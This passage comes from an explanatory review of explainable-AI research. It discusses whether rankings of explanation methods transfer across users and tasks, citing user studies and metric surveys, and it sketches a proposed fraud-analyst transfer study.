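| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heat maps significantly improved accuracy for both factory workers and radiologists, and both groups followed the AI's correct predictions more often. With heat maps, the workers overruled more wrong predictions but the radiologists overruled fewer, a difference that may be due to chance. A hospital that adopts heat maps because they helped factory workers catch the AI's errors might not get the same benefit. The study compared one kind of explanation with none, so it does not show whether a ranking of several methods would carry over.

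Differences in experience within a profession seem to matter less. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 61 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI's predictions and then with explanations added. The rank correlation between experience and the gain from explanations was −0.08, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.33 to 0.18, so a strong relation is unlikely but a moderate one is possible. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested several levels of explanation with 28 clinicians and found that diagnostic performance did not depend on experience. Neither study included lay people, who make up most samples in this research.

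A study of language models offers a hint that the best explanation depends on what the user knows. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants saw the answer alone or with one of four additions:

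- the reasoning trace, which is the text the model generated before answering
- a summary of that trace
- an argument for the answer
- arguments both for and against it

People did best with the trace or the two-sided arguments. They were right 60.4% of the time with either, compared with 53.8% with the answer alone. With the trace, they accepted 76% of the correct answers but rejected only about 45% of the wrong ones. With the two-sided arguments, they accepted 68% of the correct answers and rejected 53% of the wrong ones.

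Palod and colleagues report that traces and summaries helped most when participants were familiar with a problem, while two-sided arguments helped most when participants doubted they could solve it. A change like this would make a ranking from one group misleading for another. But each condition had only about 200 judgements before the researchers divided them by familiarity, and the largest difference in overall accuracy, 6.6 points, could be due to chance. Participants also rated their own familiarity with each problem, so the result does not compare experts with novices.

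### What researchers report

There is little evidence on whether rankings carry over, partly because few studies test explanations with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that such studies make up 0.7% of the field's papers. Some of the evaluations included only two or three domain experts. Many simply asked participants whether a method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one.

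*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) reviewed 11 surveys of how researchers evaluate explanations. It found that researchers rely heavily on tests without users and often introduce a metric without saying what property it measures or where it is valid. One survey identified close to 100 metrics and found papers that used the same name for different calculations.

Their proposed remedy is a standard form, the XAI Evaluation Card, for every paper that introduces a metric. Its four sections cover the metric's identity, the context in which it applies, evidence that it works, and its relation to other metrics. The card also includes a description of how a method could score well without being better. In a completed example for the deletion metric, the risk given is that an explanation could score well by choosing features whose removal makes the input look unnatural.

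The form would make metrics easier to compare, but it has no field for whether high or low scores are better. In its example, a high deletion score counts as good, although in the original definition a smaller area under the curve is better. The form also covers a metric's correlation with related metrics, but not whether the metric has predicted users' performance. A useful extra field would list the users, the task, the number of methods, and the metric's correlation with performance, including its uncertainty.

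### A study that could test transfer

To separate the effects of users and tasks, researchers would need to vary them independently. For example, they could test ten explanation methods on three tasks with both fraud analysts and trained lay people. In the first task, participants would say whether a larger purchase would raise the fraud score. In the second, they would look for an error in the model's training data, and in the third, they would approve or decline payments. Both groups would see the same cases with the same display, and the researchers would randomly choose which method accompanied each case.

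The study would have 12 conditions, including a placebo and one without explanations. Testing each condition on three tasks with two groups would make 72 combinations. At 500 decisions per combination, the study would need 36,000, almost ten times as many as the Feedzai study collected. The analysts' half would take about 300 hours at a minute per decision, which is expensive but feasible if several companies share the work. Spreading the decisions over many analysts would keep a few people's habits from determining the result.

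The researchers should collect the decisions in two rounds with different participants. Mohseni and colleagues point out that participants can't unlearn what a study taught them, so a second round with the same people would also measure practice. The correlation between rounds shows how stable each ranking is. Suppose the methods' accuracies correlate at 0.6 between rounds of the same task with the same type of user, at 0.55 between analysts and lay people, and at 0.1 between tasks. The ranking would then carry over to other users but not to other tasks. If the two rounds of the same task correlated at only 0.1, the study could not show whether the ranking carries over to either.

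The choice of methods also affects reliability. Discarding weak candidates first is sensible before an ordinary user study, but the remaining methods differ less from each other. If σ falls from 3 points to 1.5, the reliability with 500 decisions falls from 0.74 to 0.41. A transfer study should therefore include some methods that are likely to do badly. It should leave the placebo out of the correlation, because two groups could agree that every real method beats a placebo but disagree about how the real methods rank.

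To test whether metrics predict people's results, researchers would choose a few metrics in advance and use them to score the same explanations people were tested with. If they tried 20 metrics unrelated to people's results, they should expect about one to correlate significantly by chance.

The SimEvals results suggest that LIME should do better than SHAP on the question about a larger purchase and worse on the data error. Nobody knows whether methods rank in the same order on either of these simpler tasks as they do on the real payment decisions. If they did on one, researchers could use that task to compare new methods for fraud analysts at much lower cost.
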